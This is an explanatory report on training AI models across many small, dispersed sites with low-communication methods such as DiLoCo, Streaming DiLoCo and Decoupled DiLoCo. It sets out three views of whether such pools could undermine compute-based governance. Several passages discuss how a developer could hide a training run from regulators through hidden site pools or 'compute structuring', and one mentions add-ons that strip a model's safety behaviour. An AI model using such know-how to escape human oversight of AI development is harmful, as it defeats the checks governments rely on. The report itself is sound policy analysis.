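# Training AI models across many small, dispersed sites

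## Why large training runs are usually kept in one place

Training a large AI model means running one enormous calculation on many chips at once, often for weeks or months. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was trained on 8 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in 12 hours. In 2024, according to the same paper, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs about two months. For 2026, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Chips that share a calculation have to exchange results constantly, and an ordinary internet connection is far too slow for that exchange in its plain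 form. Developers therefore usually put the chips in one building or on one campus and connect them with special high-speed links.

Since 2023, starting with a method called DiLoCo, researchers have found ways to cut the amount of data exchanged during training by factors of up to several hundred, and a few companies have trained models over the public internet. Those models are small by current standards, but they raise the possibility that a developer could spread a large run over many modest sites instead of building one conspicuous facility. A site here means one location with its own chips and only a slow link, such as the internet, to other sites. A pool is all the sites that work on one run.

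### What happens in a training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in steps. In each step the chips take a batch, which is a large sample of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and run it through the model. This is the forward pass. In the backward pass they compare the predictions with the real text and work out, for every weight, how a small change in it would alter the error. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. The step ends with the weight update, which in its simplest form is

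w ← w − ηg

where w is the list of weights, g is the gradient and η is a small number that sets how far the weights move.

Training steps must happen in order because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. Adding chips can speed up a run only by dividing the work inside a step, and the chips must then combine their results before the next step can begin.

Data parallelism is one way to divide the work. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas average their gradients before each weight update so that they stay identical. The traffic is one number per weight per step, regardless of how much text each replica has processed.

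Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead. A language model consists of layers that process the text one after another, and each machine holds only some of them, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. Each machine passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next, and the machines later pass gradients for those activations in the opposite direction. The amount of data sent depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers. The drawback is that machines spend time waiting for one another. If a batch goes through in one piece, only one machine works at a time, so developers split the batch into micro-batches and feed them in one behind another.

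Large runs combine these methods with tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among chips. The chips must swap results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over their fastest links. Falcon-180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, was trained on 4,096 GPUs arranged as 64 replicas, each with 8 pipeline stages, and each stage was split across 8 chips. To spread such a run over several sites, a developer would keep each group of 8 chips at one site and use data or pipeline parallelism over the slower links between sites, since those methods communicate less often.

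### The cost of a slow link

How slow is too slow? Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of a model like DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The calculation assumes a 60 Mbps (megabits per second) connection, a typical upload speed for a household, and the naive form of data parallelism, in which replicas exchange the full gradient at every step as 32-bit numbers. Each replica has to send its gradient and receive the combined one, hence the factor of 2:

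2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek v3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At 8 days per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that could synchronise over such a link in under ten minutes would have only about 600 million parameters.

A well-funded project could buy a faster connection than a household has, but the naive method would still be too slow. At 1 gigabit per second, the 5,000 years fall to about 300. To fit 235,000 steps into two months, a run has to finish one every 22 seconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, moving the gradients that quickly would require about 2 terabits per second, more than 30,000 times the household speed.

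Data centres do work at such speeds. Nvidia rates NVLink, which connects neighbouring chips, at 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, the usual yardstick chip for AI computing. In one direction, that is 60,000 times as fast as the household link. Connections between servers are slower, commonly 400 gigabits per second per chip in H100 clusters, but still more than 6,000 times as fast as the household link. Each chip also has its own connection and needs to move only a slice of the gradient. Delays are shorter within a cluster too. Epoch AI takes 9 microseconds as a reasonable figure for a message between chips, whereas light in a glass fibre needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres.

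Practical training across sites therefore requires changing the procedure so that replicas exchange less data or exchange it less often. Calculations about network links cannot show whether the resulting model is as good.

### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second, a measure of how fast a chip works, is a different quantity.) For language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

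C = 6 × N × D

C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token in training. The forward pass takes roughly 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet in 2024. It used 1 trillion tokens, so the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, N in the rule counts only the parameters that a token passes through. DeepSeek v3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and its run took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its replicas would still have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion, so a model of this type does little computation relative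 to the data it has to move.

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra is probably larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. All these numbers are rough because leading developers seldom publish how much compute they used. When too little is public, Epoch AI estimates the size of a run from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models of known size, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

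| Training run | Approximate size in FLOP | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | just under 10²⁷ | *New York Times*, via Parekh |

A frontier run is one of the largest of its time. Training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). However, the size of a run is only a loose guide to the model's ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026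 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These models compete with OpenAI's, but that is at most about a tenth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Large companies also have reason to train in more than one place. The biggest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain at a single location. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has disclosed the distances between them. These companies can also connect their buildings with dedicated fibre-optic cable, so moving data between sites is a much smaller problem for them than for volunteers on household lines.

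Policy discussions often conflate the two situations, and Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for them. Distributed training takes place at several distant sites under one central coordinator. Decentralised training has no central coordinator and uses chips contributed by many independent parties. They give INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training, although they add that no project is fully decentralised yet. In practice, a run counts as decentralised if it has many independent contributors.

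A pool of hidden sites under one organisation would count as distributed training, because one party would own the chips and direct the work. It would not depend on strangers who might drop out or send bad results, as decentralised projects do. But it would probably have to use the slow links of a decentralised run, since private high-capacity cable between secret locations would itself be conspicuous. Evidence from both kinds of training is therefore relevant, though neither kind matches this case exactly.

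### Why governance proposals depend on large clusters

Many proposals for governing AI start from the hardware that training needs, because software is easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas a frontier run has needed a huge number of expensive chips in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and outsiders can follow their construction in satellite images and building permits. Only a handful of firms can afford them, so a government knows whom to question.

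Regulators can attach duties to the size of a training run, as the European Union's AI Act does with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a rule uses compute as a rough proxy for capability, and it works only if developers cannot conceal how much they use. Some proposals would also preserve governments' ability to halt the training or use of a dangerous model, which is far easier when the chips are in a few known buildings.

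Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training weakens these assumptions. One of their worries is "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run into smaller workloads with different cloud providers so that no provider sees the whole run. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also stress that spreading chips across sites doesn't reduce the number a run needs. A developer still has to obtain and power them, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay relevant.

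### Two questions, and what "meaningful" means

The traditional fear about evasion concerns a haven, a territory where a large computing facility could run without effective interference from any government. A haven is hard to arrange because it needs a willing or powerless host, a great deal of electricity and a steady supply of chips, and other states would probably notice it. Several modest hidden sites might offer an alternative if together they could provide meaningful training compute. Even with enough chips in total, though, they might not replace a haven, because too many sites could be discovered before the training run finished.

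Whether a pool is "meaningful" depends on whether it is measured against the frontier or against a fixed danger. In the frontier sense, a pool is meaningful if it can carry out a training run close in size to the largest of its day. The largest runs grow about fivefold a year, so a pool that does not grow soon stops qualifying.

In the fixed sense, a pool is meaningful if it can train a model with a particular dangerous capability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. The compute needed for this does not rise when the leading companies build larger data centres. It tends to fall as training methods improve, while the necessary hardware becomes commonplace. GPT-4 was a frontier run when it was trained, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than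 20 runs of that size in a month.

Anthropic's disclosure set off a small argument over this distinction on the forum LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters that nobody monitors may be able to match the capabilities of leading models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models but probably not the strongest, and that the implication depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. In an example based on his own guesses, Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods that arrived in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, so matching that model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 1,000 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

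## Three views on what dispersed sites could achieve

Researchers, developers and commentators have drawn three different conclusions from much the same evidence. On the pooling view, a developer can combine small sites to do the work of a large cluster, so rules that cover only large clusters will fail. On the shortage view, the training methods work, but the people likely to use them will not gather enough chips to train a frontier model. On the existing-model view, dispersed sites should not be judged by whether they can pretrain a frontier model, because anyone who already has a capable model needs compute mainly to adapt and run it. Several people hold parts of more than one view.

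### The pooling view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. Such an agreement would achieve little if developers could train large models without anyone noticing, and one of the institute's researchers, Robi Rahman, has examined that possibility. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reasons roughly as follows:

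1. Rules based on compute work only if regulators know who has large collections of chips.
2. Regulators can know this today because frontier developers prefer large clusters, which use too much power and land to hide.
3. Methods of the DiLoCo family let chips train a model together over links thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre.
4. A developer that wants to escape the rules can therefore spread its chips over sites too small for the rules to cover.
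5. Rules that apply only to large clusters will miss that developer.

Spreading chips out is inconvenient, so a developer needs a reason to take step 4. Chips in one place exchange data faster, one team can maintain them, and the run recovers more easily when hardware breaks. Rahman acknowledges this, but the developer he has in mind is well funded and accepts the inconvenience because the rules would otherwise stop it.

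The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is one of several that training across dispersed sites might exceed. California's SB 53 places duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above the same figure. MIRI proposes banning pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP. In Rahman's simulation, pools of small sites can exceed all these thresholds, but he fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many.

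Rahman considers it a robust finding that the thresholds would be crossed, but he considers the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of his paper calls the resulting models frontier-level, which is generous by the standards of late 2026, when a run at the highest threshold would be about a tenth the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Rahman's finding is more relevant to the fixed sense of "meaningful", though the Claude models of 2026 show that a run of that size does not necessarily produce a weak model.

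*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through the chips themselves, also warns that frontier training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The review discusses the more radical view of the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Rahman, by contrast, thinks compute rules can survive if governments add other tools, such as chip tracking and whistleblower programmes.

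Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has followed the subject for years in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He asks who can train powerful models, whether or not anyone is hiding. In 2024 Google published DiPaCo, a technique for training a large network across groups of chips in distant places. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 367*, commented that Google's path to a world-spanning AI system led through "breaking AI policy". He explained his reasoning a year later in *Import AI 409* (2025). Much AI policy assumes that powerful models will come from a few organisations, each with a huge amount of its own compute. If dispersed training produces models good enough to earn money, loose federations could pool their chips and become a new type of developer.

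Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, estimates that about five companies can assemble enough compute to train a competitive model in any given six months, and that perhaps ten will be able to in the coming years. Universities, governments and independent groups do not carry out frontier training runs. Pooling their compute in federations would allow them to, which is why Clark calls decentralised training a "political technology".

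His forecasts have held up fairly well. In April 2025 he predicted a distributed run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by that December, when the start-up Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. He had also predicted a 30-billion-parameter run by April 2025, and he counted Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 as fulfilling that forecast. This is more debatable, because INTELLECT-2 began with a finished 32-billion-parameter model and trained it further, which is much easier for a dispersed network than starting from random weights.

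Clark (2025) suspects in *Import AI 418* that centralised training will always perform better than dispersed training because it loses less time to communication, but adds that even narrowing the gap could change who can train large models. When Covenant AI's model came out, he estimated in *ImportAI 449* that it was trained on about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. He can imagine many of the models on people's own devices coming from distributed training, while cloud services mostly run proprietary models from huge data centres.

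A federation of universities would have no reason to hide, and its members would share the work of acquiring chips, whereas an organisation running a secret pool would have to acquire all the chips itself and keep them secret. Clark's argument therefore supports the claim that small sites can achieve something together, but does little to show that they can do so unnoticed.

### The pooling view as a hope

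The companies that build decentralised training make almost the same inference and welcome the result. Kryś and colleagues describe the companies' shared aim as collecting enough compute from a community to create open, collectively owned models that can rival the leading commercial products. Prime Intellect (2024) invited anyone to contribute resources to such models. After training INTELLECT-1, the company announced that large-scale training was "no longer confined to large corporations" (quoted in *INTELLECT-1 release*) and named frontier model sizes as the next step. Lidin and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *Covenant-72B* for Covenant AI's run, which participants could join without prior approval.

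*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents as a hope much the same outcome that others fear. It describes compute as a bottleneck through which governments can control AI, and decentralised training as a direct attack on that bottleneck. The paper argues that networks of smaller actors can train capable models too if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer hardware, and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

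Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, another company in the field, made the most detailed case for the hope before most of the runs had taken place. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) answers four objections.

The first objection is that internet links are too slow. Long responds that researchers had already trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over connections of 200 megabits per second at roughly half the normal speed, and that compression could remove most of the remaining delay. Another objection is that a large model will not fit on small machines. He answers that many machines can each hold a few layers, since a single layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 gigabytes.

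Cost is harder to dismiss, because a network of strangers has overheads that a company with its own data centre avoids. Long points to some savings, such as cheap power from small sources and no need for central cooling. But he mainly argues that cost matters less than quality, because users choose the best model and their extra use lets its developer recover a higher training bill. If more compute keeps producing better models, whoever can assemble the most compute will win.

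The last objection is that a volunteer network will never be big enough. Long concedes much of this. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. Networks that pay their participants have grown far larger. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the chips in Meta's planned purchase would consume. Long infers that a network with the right incentives can outgrow any single company.

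The Bitcoin comparison is the strongest part of Long's case, but it has weakened since 2024. Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is now only about as much power as 17 of the largest AI sites use. Mining machines also can't train models. Long notes that mining involves no floating-point operations, the arithmetic that training depends on, which is why he compares the two in watts. Bitcoin shows that payment can draw a vast amount of hardware into a network, but someone would still have to supply hardware that can train models. Miners also earn coins as they go, whereas a training network has little to sell until it has finished a model. Long answers that a small network can begin by adapting existing open models for narrow uses and grow from there.

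Progress has been slower than some developers hoped. Kryś and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that Prime Intellect aimed to match o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released that spring, by the end of the year. In March 2026 Covenant AI's model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023.

### The shortage view

In early 2025, the case against the pooling view was that links were too slow and chips too scarce. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published that March, covers both problems. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Small data centres might manage it, but they would need new algorithms and a lot of fibre-optic cable.

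Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, called the fears about policy overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies had enough data centre compute for frontier models, even when all of each company's locations were counted together, so there were few companies to watch. Anyone else would need scarce chips and millions or even billions of dollars, and laying cables between the sites would require visible construction work.

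Slow links are no longer enough reason to rule out training a frontier model across dispersed sites. The largest model that anyone had trained over the internet by March 2025 had 10 billion parameters, and a year later Covenant AI had trained one seven times as large over existing connections. In December 2025 Jaime Sevilla, also of Epoch AI, reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralised training and concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit its scale any time soon. Neither he nor anyone else has shown that a frontier run would work.

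Transformer's article also raised the possibility of dispersed reinforcement learning, which has since become more important. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores, and the chips exchange data less often than in pretraining. Erdil warned that nobody yet understood what this would mean for dispersed training. Within weeks, Prime Intellect had begun INTELLECT-2, which used reinforcement learning with contributors on several continents.

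The argument from scarce chips has held up better, and Sevilla builds his case on it. He first concedes that most of the engineering problems can be solved. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic techniques for reducing traffic, and developers could add others. Machines that differ in speed or drop out unexpectedly are a serious nuisance, as are contributors who do not trust one another, but he expects good engineering to overcome these problems.

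The remaining obstacle is getting enough chips. The companies that have enough can build efficient data centres, so they have little reason to train over the internet. Smaller firms and volunteer networks do so instead, but their largest runs have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. The dispersed runs have been growing faster than the frontier runs, but Sevilla thinks they are unlikely to catch up before the end of the decade. Even with equal compute, they would produce somewhat weaker models because of the techniques they use to save bandwidth.

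Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any improvement that helps their smaller rivals. The field's history supports this. DiLoCo came from Google DeepMind, and Sevilla notes that both Google DeepMind and Meta have done significant research on decentralised training, partly because the methods help them reuse older hardware and cope with failures. Large companies also have advantages that algorithms cannot remove. For example, the fastest memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

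Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the best-known start-ups in decentralised training had raised around $145 million in total. According to the analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, Microsoft alone had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That is about 70 times as much, before any spending on chips.

The shortage view is convincing for volunteers and start-ups racing the largest companies, but it is less informative about a hidden pool. Sevilla and Rahman could both be right, because Sevilla asks how much compute open networks are likely to attract, while Rahman asks what a well-funded developer could do with chips it buys itself. Sevilla's premise that rich companies will prefer large data centres also assumes that they are allowed to build them. Under a strict treaty, a developer might have to choose between a dispersed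 run and no run.

The point about rapid adoption is also limited. If Google adopts every improvement, a pool of small sites will stay behind Google, which matters in the frontier sense of "meaningful" but not in the fixed sense.

Neither Sevilla nor Kryś and colleagues conclude that governments can ignore dispersed training. Sevilla expects dispersed runs not to trail very far behind, and he says they limit regulators' power to reach smaller models through data centres. Rules that depend on large facilities can be sure of covering only models too big for a dispersed network to train. Kryś and colleagues would not be surprised if the use of these methods exploded over the next few years, as the use of blockchain networks did a decade earlier. They hold the shortage view only about who leads the field.

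### The existing-model view

Both sides of the dispute over chips have mostly asked whether a pool could pretrain a large model from nothing. The existing-model view drops that requirement. No one source sets the view out in full, but its premises appear in works by Kryś and colleagues, Clark and Long:

1. Capable models already exist, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.
2. Post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and skills, needs much less communication than pretraining and can need far less compute.
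3. A finished model can run in separate copies that have no need to exchange gradients.
4. The harm an actor can do depends on the best model it can obtain and adapt, whoever pretrained it.
5. A group of sites far too small for a frontier run could therefore still be dangerous.

The technical support for the second premise comes mainly from reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues explain that in pretraining, every pass through the data leads to a weight update that the replicas must share. In reinforcement learning, the model may go through a thousand passes for each update, because it writes out long attempts at a problem before receiving a score. Most of the sites can generate these attempts and send back only the text and the scores. They need fresh weights from time to time, but can keep working with slightly outdated ones while waiting.

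Adapting a model usefully can also take little compute. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent has ten hours on a single H100 to improve a small open model. In early 2026 results he reports, the best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Human teams, without the same limits on time and hardware, had produced versions that reached 51.1%. These models were tiny, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the results are not evidence about dangerous skills. Long's examples of what small networks could do first are more relevant to that concern, because they include add-ons that alter the safety behaviour a model's designers gave it.

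Running a model requires even less coordination. Kryś and colleagues point out that one high-end desktop computer with enough memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. In 2025 Clark reported on Prima.cpp, a program that divides a model among household devices. Its developers ran models with 70 billion parameters on a cluster of two laptops, a desktop and a phone.

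The best argument for this view is that it starts with the danger. If a downloadable model were one step of adaptation away from giving substantial help with a biological weapon, a government that watched only for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would miss that step, and whether a pool can match GPT-6 Astra would be irrelevant. Holders of the other views partly agree. Rahman concentrates on pretraining because he considers it the hardest phase for a dispersed developer, and he expects later training to be relatively easy.

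Kryś and colleagues identify two limits to this view. First, running thousands of copies of a model at once, unlike running one at home, still takes specialised chips, usually in central clusters, and costs more than most actors can afford. Governments can therefore still intervene in large-scale use after a developer has released a model's weights. Second, if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so, people outside those companies would have to use older models or pretrain new ones themselves, and the amount of compute that a pool can gather would matter again.

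If adapting a model takes only a few chips, one hidden site may be enough, and spreading the work across many sites adds complication without much benefit. On this view, the clearest use for a large pool of chips is running a great many copies of a model. This threat differs from a secret frontier training run, and rules about the size of training runs do not address it.

### Where the views part

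The disagreements come down to five points:

1. How far developers can cut communication. Long sees no fundamental technical barrier. Sevilla is optimistic but expects some techniques to fail at scale or in combination. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible when developers split a single model between machines, as pipeline parallelism does, and very large models on small sites would need exactly that.

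2. What the runs show. For Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B proves that open participation works on an unprecedented scale. Clark accepts that it is a real achievement and still places it a long way from the frontier. By Rahman's figures the run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run at California's threshold would be about 200 times as large.

3. How much compute dispersal wastes. Sevilla calls the loss of quality modest in the runs so far, yet his own rough extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 replicas would need six times the compute of a centralised one. Rahman's results depend on a similar leap from small experiments.

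4. How many chips someone can gather, and for which task. Long looks to Bitcoin and expects paid networks to outgrow any company, whereas Sevilla expects them to remain short of the frontier. Neither forecast covers a state or a rich company that buys chips in secret. On the existing-model view the required number may be small anyway, at least for adapting a model.

5. Whether dispersal protects a run. Rahman fears that small sites would escape rules written for large ones. Heim and Pilz reply that the money and the chips would still be hard to conceal. The decentralised runs cannot decide between them, because their developers announced them publicly and, in most cases, invited others to join.

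## How training methods reduce communication between sites

Most low-communication methods keep a full copy of the model at each site. If a developer instead splits one model between sites, the machines have to compress activations, which is harder than compressing gradients.

### Communicating less often

DiLoCo builds on local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simple weight update w ← w − ηg. In local SGD, each replica takes several such steps on its own data without contacting the others. The replicas then average their weights and continue from the average. Federated averaging, developed for training on phones and other personal devices, works in much the same way. Most work before DiLoCo synchronised the replicas at least once every 20 steps, which is too often for sites with poor connections.

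Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, stretched the interval to 500 steps. Their method uses two optimisers, an optimiser being the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The inner optimiser is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for every weight. The outer optimiser combines the replicas. One round goes as follows:

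1. Each replica i copies the shared weights w.
2. It takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data, which leaves it with weights wᵢ.
3. It sends the others its pseudo-gradient, dᵢ = w − wᵢ. This is the difference that the H steps have made, and the outer optimiser treats it like a gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients. With R replicas, d = (1/R) Σ dᵢ.
5. The outer optimiser takes one outer step:

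m ← βm + d

w ← w − α(d + βm)

Here m is the momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients; β is the fraction of it that survives from one round to the next; and α is the outer learning rate. This update is known as Nesterov momentum. With β = 0 and α = 1, it would average the replicas' weights, as local SGD does. DiLoCo uses β = 0.9 and α = 0.7. If the replicas move in the same direction round after round, the momentum builds up until each outer step is seven times as long as it would be with plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain SGD and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, as outer optimisers, and both did worse.

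The experiments used models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. In the main one, a 150-million-parameter model first trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then trained for 64,000 more steps each and communicated every 500 steps, or 128 times in total. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, which means that when predicting unseen text it was on average about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens. Ordinary data parallelism with the same number of steps and the same amount of computation communicated 500 times as often and reached a slightly worse perplexity of 15.30.

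A single replica that used the same amount of computation to take eight times as many sequential steps reached a lower perplexity than DiLoCo, 14.72, but took eight times as long. Lengthening the interval between synchronizations from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%. Training the replicas on different kinds of text also had little effect on the final result.

Even a 500-fold reduction in communication is too little for a very large model on an ordinary connection. For a model the size of DeepSeek v3 on a 60 Mbps household link, it would shorten the 5,000 years of exchanges to about 10 years. DiLoCo also needs more memory than ordinary training, which stores three numbers per parameter: the weight and AdamW's two running averages. DiLoCo adds a copy of the shared weight and the outer momentum, for a total of five.

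### Spreading the traffic out

Under DiLoCo, a link sits idle for hundreds of steps, then carries a full-size message while the replicas wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to address this.

The first change was to divide the model into fragments of three layers each. The replicas still exchange each fragment every H steps, but they exchange different fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, they might exchange the first after steps 100 and 200 and the second after steps 150 and 250. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so the largest message shrinks to an eighth of its former size, though the total amount of data exchanged stays the same.

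Replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for fragment p, takes τ more inner steps, and then mixes the combined result with its own version:

wₚ ← λwₚ + (1 − λ)w̃ₚ

Here wₚ is the replica's current version of the fragment, w̃ₚ is the version that the outer optimiser has produced from all the replicas, and λ is the weight given to the local version, for example one half. The arriving version is slightly out of date by then. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. (The loss is the prediction error that training reduces, and perplexity is another way of expressing it.)

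Finally, the replicas send each value of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits. One bit gives the sign and three give the rough size as a power of two. The receiver adds the values at 32-bit precision so that rounding errors do not accumulate.

The longest test of all three changes together used a model with 1 billion parameters, two replicas and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism had the same loss, 2.45. Data parallelism had exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo had exchanged 11, or 400 times less. The longer interval accounts for a factor of 100 and the shorter numbers for the remaining factor of 4. Douillard and colleagues estimated that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, training would take about 9 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 with data parallelism.

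The Streaming DiLoCo paper also simulated larger models to estimate compute utilisation, the share of time in which chips calculate rather than wait for communication. For models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo reached 95% utilisation with 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300. The simulation ignored the links inside each site and did not measure model quality, so it is evidence only about speed.

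Adopting only part of the method is risky. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) used the overlap without the fragments in tests at 1.5 billion parameters. Training diverged, meaning the loss shot up and did not recover, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Exchanging the model in fragments apparently makes training stable enough to tolerate late updates.

### Training past slow and failed sites

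In both versions of DiLoCo the replicas move in lockstep, so the slowest site sets the pace and a broken one can halt the run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the lockstep. Each replica becomes a "learner" that trains without waiting for anyone. A separate program, the "syncer", keeps the shared weights and the outer optimiser. It handles one fragment at a time:

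1. Each learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until at least K of the M learners have reported. K is the minimum quorum.
3. It leaves a short grace window for other learners to report.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their versions and takes an outer step.
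5. It sends out the new version. The learners overwrite their own copies when it arrives and carry on.

The grace window uses only time that would otherwise go to waste. If an exchange may stretch over τ training steps, the spare time is

slack = τs − (q + c)

where s is the duration of a training step, q the time it takes to reach the quorum and c the time the exchange itself takes. The window may last at most γ × slack, with γ below 1 as a safety margin.

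Learners that work at different speeds will have processed different amounts of data, so the syncer gives each one a weight in the merger:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The first factor gives more weight to a learner that has processed more data. The second gives more weight to one that processes more data per step, on the theory that its updates are of higher quality. If two learners have taken the same number of steps but one has processed half as many tokens, that one counts a quarter as much.

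In the main experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the learners exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. The quorum was one learner. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, the model averaged 54.4 on a set of text benchmarks when the syncer waited for all eight, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the chips were never idle, but the score fell to 51.4. Adding the window raised the score to 55.3 and still kept the chips busy. Google DeepMind (2026) presents mixing chip generations as a way to get more use out of older hardware.

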